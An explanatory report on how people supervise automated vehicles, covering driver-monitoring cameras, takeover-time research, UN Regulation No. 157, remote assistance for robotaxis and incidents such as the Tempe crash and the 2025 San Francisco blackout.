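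The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures, poor oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Her lawyers argued that she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used for work, Fox News reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. Her conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

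Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The human in an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The phrase fits Tempe only in part, because Vasquez broke a clear rule and an attentive operator would have had a fair chance of avoiding the crash. But Uber knew that its software made mistakes, and it relied mainly on a person to catch them, a job that people are known to do badly.

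### Cameras that watch the driver

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that raised an alert if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Carmakers have also adopted cameras that monitor the driver in systems they sell to the public. Many earlier systems checked only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, usually by sensing small turning forces. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 103 Tesla users, who reported that such checks were easy to defeat or misunderstand. Hands-free systems can't use these checks, so they track the driver's head and eyes to tell whether she is paying attention.

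Ford's BlueCruise, one of these, steers and controls speed on certain mapped motorways while the driver watches with her hands off the wheel. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night at well over 110 km/h, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. In both cases, a car ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, much as the lead car had moved aside in the Volvo experiment.

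NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes how the driver monitoring fell short. Ford's system counted drivers as distracted once they had looked away from the road for more than five seconds without a break. At the San Antonio car's speed, it would travel about 167 metres in that time. Any brief look at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for four seconds and glance up for one, spending 80% of the journey looking elsewhere without an alert. The San Antonio driver had looked away repeatedly, with minimal glances at the road, and the investigators concluded that the car's navigation display was probably the distraction.

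The camera also could not distinguish between objects along the same line of sight, so it treated a phone held in front of the road as the road. The Philadelphia driver could therefore have used her phone without an alert, and the investigators thought she probably had been using it. Alcohol had also impaired her, and Ford had designed the system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication. She was driving about 43 km/h over the limit through roadworks. Given her impairment and speed, better gaze tracking alone might not have saved the people she hit.

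Some of these gaps look fixable. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short glances over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. Ford told CNN it would take the recommendations seriously and noted that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

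A camera is much less useful for finding out what the driver expects the car to do. Above 65 mph (about 105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. At long range the sensors could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing would endanger the traffic behind. Ford said it did not expect the current generation of its separate emergency braking system to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions either. The owner's manual warned of various limitations but did not specifically mention either of these. A driver could therefore be watching a stopped car ahead, be rated attentive by the camera, and reasonably expect the Ford to brake. The drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment were looking at the obstacle, so a gaze tracker would have rated them attentive too.

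Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to take an active part. One way to do the second is to have the person drive while the computer monitors. In a simulator study with 91 people, de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared drivers who supervised automation with drivers who drove themselves, with a computer ready to take control if an eye tracker found them distracted. The design called for the computer not to announce when it was helping, so that people would be less tempted to rely on it. Although the driver of such a car would still be driving, the eye tracker could fail to detect that she was distracted if she stared ahead while thinking of something else.

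## How long it takes a person to take back control

The driver of a Level 3 car can read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on the dashboard, because it is approaching something it cannot handle. She does not have to monitor the road for long periods, which people do badly, but she may know nothing about the traffic around her when the request comes. Her time budget is the time between the request and the point where the car can no longer drive itself. In more than a decade of studies, researchers have recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds.

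### From the request to stable control

A takeover starts when the system reaches a limit, such as the end of the motorway, faded lane markings or a lorry stopped across the lane. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, distinguish scheduled handovers, which the car can announce early because the route is known, from imminent ones, where the problem has just appeared. They noted that researchers had mostly studied imminent handovers, although ordinary motorway trips end with a scheduled one at the exit.

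When a takeover request comes, the driver has to notice it, look up from what she is doing and put her hands back on the wheel. She checks the road and the mirrors, works out what is happening, and begins to steer or brake. For a while afterwards she controls the car less steadily than usual. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites average times for the early steps from a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013). Drivers looked up from their task after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked their mirrors after about 3 seconds. Other simulator research cited in the paper suggests that control may take up to 20 or even 40 seconds to settle fully.

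People don't always finish one step before they start the next. In Gold's experiment, drivers first deliberately steered or braked after an average of 2.1 seconds when they had a time budget of 5 seconds, and after 2.9 seconds when they had 7. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports these figures. Drivers took about 3 seconds on average to check their mirrors, so many probably began to steer or brake before they knew what was beside or behind them.

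Studies also differ on when a takeover ends. The international standard for these terms measures takeover time up to the start of manual driving, which researchers interpret in two ways, according to Liang and colleagues. Some stop timing when the driver puts her hands on the wheel or presses a button. Others stop at her first deliberate control input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Liang and colleagues chose the deliberate input, partly because getting the hands into position is close to a reflex and takes about as long in an easy situation as in a hard one. Times measured only until the hands are in position are shorter and show little about how drivers cope with difficult traffic.

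Even a deliberate input does not prove that the driver understands the situation, since she may brake only because an alarm startled her. Wintersberger and colleagues called a handover "sufficient" when the driver is physically able to steer and control the speed, and "full" only when she has regained complete situation awareness. They pointed out that few studies measure how long awareness takes to return, although a driver needs it to be truly in control. Its return is hard to time partly because nothing visible marks it. They suggested watching for a scan of all the mirrors or for steady driving, but had not yet settled how steady the driving had to be.

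### Rebuilding a picture of the traffic

Lu and colleagues measured how awareness of surrounding traffic builds up in people who are watching the road but not driving. They showed 34 people aged 20 to 31 animated clips from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars nearby. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, the viewers placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

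Viewers made fewer mistakes about a car's lane after watching for 3 seconds than after 1, but did not improve further with more time. Their counts of the cars did not improve significantly beyond 7 seconds, nor did their accuracy in placing the cars beyond 12. Their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. They glanced at the mirrors often at first and less often later. Lu and colleagues concluded that people first find out where the cars are, and only then can follow individual cars long enough to judge their speed.

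A driver who wants to change lanes needs to know how fast the cars behind her are approaching, so a delay of 20 seconds would be serious. That estimate may be too high for fast-approaching cars, which matter most. No car in the clips differed from the viewer's own speed by more than 9 km/h, so even the fastest gained only 17.5 metres in 7 seconds. A car travelling 50 km/h faster than the viewer would gain 97 metres in that time and should be much easier to notice. In other respects, the task was easier than a real takeover. The viewers were young, knew that a test was coming, were not holding anything they had to put down first and did not have to decide what to do.

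The viewers were also poor judges of how much they had taken in. Those who felt they had enough time were not significantly more accurate than those who did not, though with data from about 30 people, the experiment could have missed a modest link between that feeling and accuracy. Still, a carmaker would be unwise to assume that a driver who takes the wheel immediately knows what is around her.

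Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, tested drivers' awareness by tracking whether they looked for hazards that might be about to appear, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry parked beside a crossing. One group drove the simulator throughout. The others let the car drive for more than a minute while they did a task inside it and were told not to look at the road. They then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before the hazard. The group that drove throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than the drivers given 4 seconds. Drivers resuming control needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who had driven throughout.

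Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, reported that experience shortens the time a driver needs to understand the situation when taking back control. Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, concluded that 6 seconds is enough for this, even for young drivers. In their simulator, 21 people with an average age of about 21 played solitaire, read, held a mock phone call or did nothing while the car drove. Six seconds before each hazard, an alert told them to take over. They anticipated hazards about as well after the tasks as after doing nothing, with no statistically significant difference.

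That result does not support the conclusion, because in the comparison condition the car also drove itself and the driver also had 6 seconds' notice. Samuel's comparison group had never given up control. Knodler and colleagues showed at most that a game or a phone call adds little to the harm automation has already done, not that 6 seconds undoes that harm, and 21 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the tasks.

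Their finding about distraction does fit more recent work. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad et al., 2026) reports a simulator experiment that combined two kinds of hazard with three levels of distraction. The kind of hazard affected drivers' responses more than the level of distraction did. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to a crash scene than to a pedestrian, and their manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian. A likely reason is that wreckage stays where it is, whereas a pedestrian may stop, carry on or turn back, so the driver also has to predict where the pedestrian will go.

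### Measured takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, combining 129 studies. The mean times averaged 2.72 seconds, but individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, as Liang and colleagues report. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

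Some drivers who are slow to take back control could do it faster. A driver who sees no danger may finish reading a paragraph before she takes the wheel. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people repeatedly took control at a simulated 70 mph in normal motorway conditions. Their times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26 seconds. Zhang and colleagues called for more research on the difference between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do it.

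Short takeover times can understate how long people need, because people with little time tend to act quickly and badly. Gold's drivers braked and steered more abruptly when they had a budget of 5 seconds to take over than when they had 7. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average with a budget of 3 seconds and 3.47 seconds with a budget of 11. Measuring takeover time under a tight budget will therefore produce a low figure, and using that figure to justify the tight budget would be circular.

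Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded in self-driving cars. The manufacturers' average response times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's figure. They present the gap as a difference between real cars and simulators, but the drivers also differ. Manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road, know that the software is unfinished, and practise taking over. The owner of a Level 3 car may be watching a film and may not have had to take over for months. Test drivers sometimes stop watching too, as the one in Tempe did, but their average response time is a poor guide to how fast a driver who is allowed to look away will react.

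### Drivers slower than the average

Experiments commonly give people seven seconds to take back control. The average takeover time is around three seconds, but some people take far longer, so seven seconds may not be enough for everyone. The distribution of takeover times has its long tail on the slow side because nobody can respond much faster than a few tenths of a second.

One of the conditions in a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues can illustrate the effect. Young drivers with nothing else to do took over in dense traffic after a mean of 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17. Suppose that their times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of those logarithms are then

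σ = √ln(1 + (1.17/3.52)²) ≈ 0.324

μ = ln 3.52 − σ²/2 ≈ 1.206

The share of drivers who need more than t seconds is the area under a standard bell curve above (ln t − μ)/σ. About 11% of drivers need more than 5 seconds, and about 1% need more than 7. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.15% of drivers above 7 seconds, so the lopsided distribution of response times makes such slow drivers about seven times as common.

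A driver who first touches the brake 6.9 seconds into a 7-second budget has met the deadline but will still hit the obstacle, because 0.1 seconds is too little time to stop or steer round it. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment that gave drivers 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds after they had taken over. Four seconds was the shortest of these times that met the researchers' limit on collisions. Applying that threshold to the lognormal example gives the following shares.

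| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet steered or braked when it runs out | Drivers who start to steer or brake with less than 4 seconds left, or not in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 11% | Nearly all |
| 7 seconds | 1% | 63% |
| 10 seconds | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| 12 seconds | Under 0.01% | 0.3% |

This calculation is only an illustration. The lognormal shape is an assumption, the 4-second threshold comes from a different experiment, and the calculation leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep or do not hear the request. But it shows how a time budget of twice the average takeover time can still be too short for most drivers.

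Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together, so whatever slows drivers down on average also tends to make their times vary more. If the mean in the example rose from 3.52 to 5 seconds and the standard deviation rose in proportion, the share of drivers needing more than 7 seconds would increase from 1% to 11%.

### How much notice to give

Very short notice is dangerous. In the simulator study *Emergency, Automation Off* (Mok et al., 2015), drivers were watching a video when they had to take back control. Few got past a road hazard safely with 2 seconds' notice, but most did with 5 or 8.

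More notice helps until drivers have all the time they can use. Beyond that, Liang and colleagues argue, the outcome slowly gets worse. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the takeover request for a false alarm and go back to her film. Handing over control long before it is necessary also wastes the automation.

The evidence that outcomes improve as drivers get a longer time budget to take over is good, but the evidence that they decline when the budget gets too long is weak. In 2018, Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable because very long budgets brought no significant gain in safety, which suggests a plateau rather than a decline. In a 2020 study, older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. Liang and colleagues propose a curve that rises and then declines, but they put no numbers on it. The outcome it plots also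 combines safety with comfort and efficiency, so the decline could reflect drivers' irritation rather than additional crashes.

Their attempt to estimate the best budget has a similar weakness. They list eleven experiments and the budget the researchers recommended in each. Leaving out one that did not report takeover times, they found the recommended budget exceeded the takeover time by an average of 6.0 seconds, while takeover took an average of 2.65 seconds. They infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. However, in eight of the eleven experiments the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried, and sometimes said it should be longer still, so drivers might have done even better with more time. Gold and colleagues themselves noted that drivers had poor situation awareness with 7 seconds, and Eriksson and Stanton thought 7 seconds might not meet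 the needs of most drivers in real takeovers.

Since drivers and situations vary so much, Liang and colleagues would replace the fixed budget with an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and a camera tracking the driver's eyes. If it expected a driver holding a tablet to need 5 seconds and added a buffer of 6, it would issue the request 11 seconds before the limit, or 336 metres at 110 km/h. For a driver already looking at an empty road, it might predict 2 seconds, add 4, and issue the request 6 seconds before the limit, or 183 metres at the same speed.

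The prediction will sometimes be wrong, so the buffer has to be large enough to cover the error. Liang and colleagues rate the research on steering and pedal sensors as solid, but consider the use of eye-tracking and heart-rate monitors to be still developing. They also expect legal disputes. If a car gives too little notice, its design may be at fault. If it usually gives plenty and the driver ignores a request, the manufacturer can call her negligent, and she can reply that the long notice had led her to believe requests were never urgent.

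The greater weakness is that a car can choose when to issue a request only if it detects the limit early enough. The budget cannot exceed the detection distance divided by the car's speed. If the sensors first identify a stopped lorry at 150 metres, a car travelling at 110 km/h can give the driver at most 4.9 seconds, even if it predicts that the driver needs longer. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the maximum is 1.3 seconds. An adaptive budget can therefore help with exits, mapped roadworks and approaching rain, but these limits were already the easiest to manage. A sudden change leaves no spare time to allocate, so the car has to respond by itself unless it was already travelling slowly or the driver was already alert.

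### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets requirements for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's supervision. The European Union and Japan apply it, but the United States does not. The maximum speed for these systems was originally 60 km/h and has been 130 km/h since 2023.

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The car has to keep driving while it waits for the driver. If she does not respond, it must perform what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may not begin this stop until at least 10 seconds after the request, unless it has a severe fault. (A car that stops in a traffic lane can create a new danger.)

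When the car has advance information about a limit, it has to issue the request early enough to wait out the 10 seconds and still stop before the limit. At 60 km/h, it travels 167 metres during the wait and another 35 while stopping at the maximum permitted braking, about 200 metres in all. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres and then 163, more than half a kilometre in all. No sensor on the car can reliably detect a limit that far ahead, so at such speeds the information has to come from a map or a traffic report.

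The driver may have less than 10 seconds before a hazard. If something unexpected happens, the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, and if a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve itself. The regulation assigns the fastest failures to an automatic system and slower problems to a person, as Bainbridge advised for industrial plants.

For those problems, 10 seconds compares fairly well with the evidence. Nearly everyone in the lognormal example has begun to steer or brake by then. Samuel's young drivers needed 8 seconds before they looked for hazards as effectively as people who had been driving. Lu's viewers could use more than 10 seconds, with 12 for placing the cars and 20 or more for judging their speed. According to a 2015 survey of the research cited by Wintersberger and colleagues, 10 seconds is suitable for most situations.

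But the driver may not use all 10 seconds. The car can hand over control once she takes hold of the wheel and it confirms that she is looking at the road or the mirrors, which might take only 2 seconds. The regulation requires the car to check her hands and eyes, which are also what the studies with the shortest takeover times measure, but not whether she understands the traffic. A conscientious driver who reacts at once may therefore take control with a poorer understanding of the traffic than one who takes her time.

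The UN forum responsible for the regulation has since turned to broader rules for all kinds of automated driving. The guidelines it published in 2024 as a basis for those rules rely less on fixed figures for one function. Under them, the manufacturer should document a case that the system is safe and keep monitoring it once customers are using it. The car must still bring itself to a safe state if the person does not respond. This approach leaves more room to match the notice to the driver and the road, but the result depends more on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence about how people take over.

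### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few drivers have had the chance to use a Level 3 car. Honda sold the first model, the Legend, in 2021, according to Clubic's *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*. Mercedes introduced its Drive Pilot system in 2022, and BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024. Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts* noted that these three companies were still the only ones with Level 3 production cars on the road in 2025.

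Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, and BMW then dropped its own system from the 7 Series it updated in spring 2026, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Chinese government approved two domestic models in December 2025 for trial use on set roads, and that Volkswagen has begun testing in Hefei and aims to deliver Level 3 cars in 2027. General Motors plans to offer eyes-off driving first on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026), a report from the company's technology showcase.

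BMW blamed its retreat from Level 3 on limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. Its system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways with separated carriageways at up to 60 km/h. Fortune (2024) reported that Mercedes's Drive Pilot was available in California and Nevada on specific freeways, in heavy traffic and in daylight. S&P Global (2026) adds that such systems regularly switched themselves off, which disappointed buyers. The consultancy TechInsights, in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), considers demand only part of the explanation and says that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it.

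The two explanations are connected. In a slow queue on a dry motorway, little can happen in 10 seconds that the car can't handle by braking, so a driver can safely look away. But restricting the system to those conditions makes it useless for most of a journey. Allowing its use at higher speeds or in bad weather would make it worth more to the buyer, but the car would need to detect hazards much further ahead to give the driver the same notice.

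Several carmakers are focusing on what the industry calls Level 2+ or Level 2++, in which the car does most of the driving, sometimes from door to door, while the driver supervises. Hyundai plans to sell such cars from the second half of 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai goes driverless in Las Vegas*. Toyota also plans to start in 2028. Its head of software development says the technology is Level 4 in engineering terms, but the company will sell it as Level 2++ for reasons of safety and explainability, Clubic reports.

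That lets the manufacturer avoid the question of how much notice to give, but it leaves the driver with none. She isn't promised 10 seconds or any other time budget, and she has to realise for herself that the car needs help.

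## One person supervising many machines

Companies that run robotaxis or drones want one person to supervise many of them, because a machine that needs its own full-time supervisor saves little labour. The delays in taking over a single machine still apply, and the machine may also have to wait while the supervisor deals with another.

### Fan-out

In robotics, fan-out is the number of machines that one person can handle. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimated it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring its performance back up.

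fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, a person can help nine others like it during those nine minutes. The fan-out, or the number of robots one person can handle, is therefore ten. An ordinary car's neglect time, or how long it can be left alone, is close to zero, so a driver can handle only one.

Neither neglect time nor interaction time is fixed. Olsen and Goodrich noted that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more, so each added robot can slow the help the others get. In their simulations, neglect time was shorter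 than it had been in advance tests. People often redirected a robot before it got stuck, or gave it only short errands because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

A person supervising ten of the robots in the example would be busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the person should supervise at most seven robots.

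Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each robot in the example waits an average of one minute before getting its minute of help, the fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5.

To measure these waits, they had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Problems the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Counting the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four computer aids the operator used. The reduction was smallest with an aid that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within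 30 seconds. Another aid highlighted upcoming busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in smoothing the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough.

Operators also need time to reorient themselves each time they switch to another drone. Cummings and Mitchell included this in interaction time because they could tell from mouse clicks when an operator turned to a drone, but not when she understood its situation. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model and reports that it is more accurate than the commonly used models based on neglect time.

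### Requests that come together

The formulas use averages, and Cummings and Mitchell state that they assume the vehicles are independent. That assumption greatly affects how long a vehicle may have to wait for help. Suppose each of ten cars needs help 5% of the time. If their problems are unrelated, two or more cars need help at once about 9% of the time, and five or more do so less than 0.01% of the time. If one cause affects them all, all ten need help at once 5% of the time. The averages and the fan-out are the same in both cases, but in the second, the last car has to wait for nine others.

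A shared cause can also make each car need help more often. A car may normally go weeks between broken traffic lights, but in a power cut the next light may be out too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and the streets jammed. Waymo was running driverless taxis in the city. When one of its cars encounters a situation its software can't resolve, it can send a question to a remote assistant.

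According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm this choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up.

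Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had performed well early in the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By the evening, more cars were sending requests for help, responses were taking longer, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, said the outage had also delayed some confirmations by affecting local connectivity, so the backlog of requests may not explain every wait.

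Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes in the affected area, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. However, Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stalled more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

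City staff trying to warn Waymo called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused the service at about 6 pm. It told the hearing that it had not stopped sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The power company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

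Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Smith, a legal scholar, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car as an independent case. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to go while the one in front is still waiting for clearance. Smith suspects that poor sorting of requests could lengthen delays well beyond what a staff shortage would cause, though he is speculating about Waymo's system.

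He also questions whether a car that behaves this way is at Level 4, where the system must handle its own fallback. If the car pauses in a live traffic lane until a person answers, which a human driver would not do, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. On that view, the remote assistant is part of the car's fallback and not just an optional adviser.

### A queue with invented rates

Companies do not disclose how often their cars ask for help, so the rates in this example are invented. The staffing and fleet size are Waymo's worldwide figures for February 2026, when it had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. Its staffing on the night of the blackout may have been different.

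Suppose an assistant takes 20 seconds to deal with a request. Seventy assistants can clear 3.5 requests a second. If 3,000 cars each send one request every half hour, 1.7 requests arrive each second. That is less than half of the assistants' capacity, so hardly any car has to wait.

Now suppose a blackout affects 1,500 cars, and each one drives for only two minutes after an answer before it has another question. The assistants are busy all the time and still fall behind. Once the queue has stopped growing, the average wait is

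number of cars / requests cleared per second − driving time − answering time

With these numbers, the average wait in the queue is 1,500/3.5 − 120 − 20, or about 289 seconds, nearly five minutes. At any moment, about 420 cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer and 1,010 are stopped in the queue.

| Cars affected | Driving time between requests | Average wait with 70 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 minutes | Practically none |
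| 800 | 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 1,500 | 2 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 1,500 | 4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 1,500 | 8 minutes | Less than a second |

The fan-out formula gives the same result. With a neglect time of half an hour, one assistant can handle 91 cars, and 70 assistants could serve a fleet twice the size of Waymo's. If neglect time falls to two minutes, each assistant can handle only seven cars, so a fleet of 1,500 needs at least 215 assistants. A manager who based staffing on the half-hour figure would have seen no sign of trouble until the power went out.

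More staff would help, but only if they were already on duty. If the intervals between requests vary at random, the queue in the example nearly reaches its full length within about six minutes, probably before anyone could be called in. Even with 140 assistants, the average wait would be over a minute. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, responded to the blackout by calling for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

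### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests to remote assistance by sending its cars information about regional power outages, so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. According to Wang, Jain told the hearing that cars with this information would not need to contact remote assistance at these junctions.

In the invented example, reducing requests is the more effective remedy. Cutting them to a quarter, so that cars drive for eight minutes between requests, nearly eliminates the wait without adding assistants. It also makes better use of human judgement, because requests that pile up from a shared cause often have the same answer. During the blackout, assistants kept answering much the same question, when the important fact was that the whole district had lost power. A person can establish that once and pass it to every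 car.

But the right answer isn't the same at every junction. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so the four-way-stop rule no longer applied there. A car that asks less has to recognise such exceptions on its own. Someone must also identify the shared cause in time, and the next one may not be a power cut. Information about dark traffic lights would not have helped on 4 July 2026, when the cause was heavy traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that the traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the city's Presidio and that some ran out of power and needed towing.

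### Advice from a distance

Waymo has one remote assistant for every 43 cars, which would be far too few if the assistants were driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says they instead answer specific questions from the car, which can use or reject the advice. They do not watch any vehicle continuously. A separate team in the United States handles more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency services after a collision.

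With this arrangement, nobody has to stare for hours at a car that rarely needs help, and the assistant doesn't have to notice trouble unprompted, which caused most of the waiting in the drone experiment. But the assistant sees only the problems that the software detects, and comes to each one without having followed what led up to it. The viewers in Lu's experiment, who had nothing else to do, were still getting better at judging other cars' speeds after 20 seconds.

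In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to say how often these staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how close a company is to the point where queues form. Only Waymo had assistants overseas. They make up half its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla said its staff can also drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles an hour.

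Markey's office was also concerned about link delay. Companies reported average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice.

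These differences in delay matter little for a car that has stopped to request advice. An overseas link at Waymo adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, whereas the cars in San Francisco stood still for minutes. A slow link matters more if the car is moving or the scene changes while the advice is on its way. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### The school bus in Austin

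On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

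Nobody was hurt. Five vehicles besides the robotaxi also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo had already announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 cars, after the road-safety regulator began looking into similar incidents.

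The car had correctly stopped for a stationary bus, but the assistant's answer sent it on. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American licence or had received outdated information over a slow link. The assistant was in Michigan and the bus was not moving, so a delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the mistake. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too hastily.

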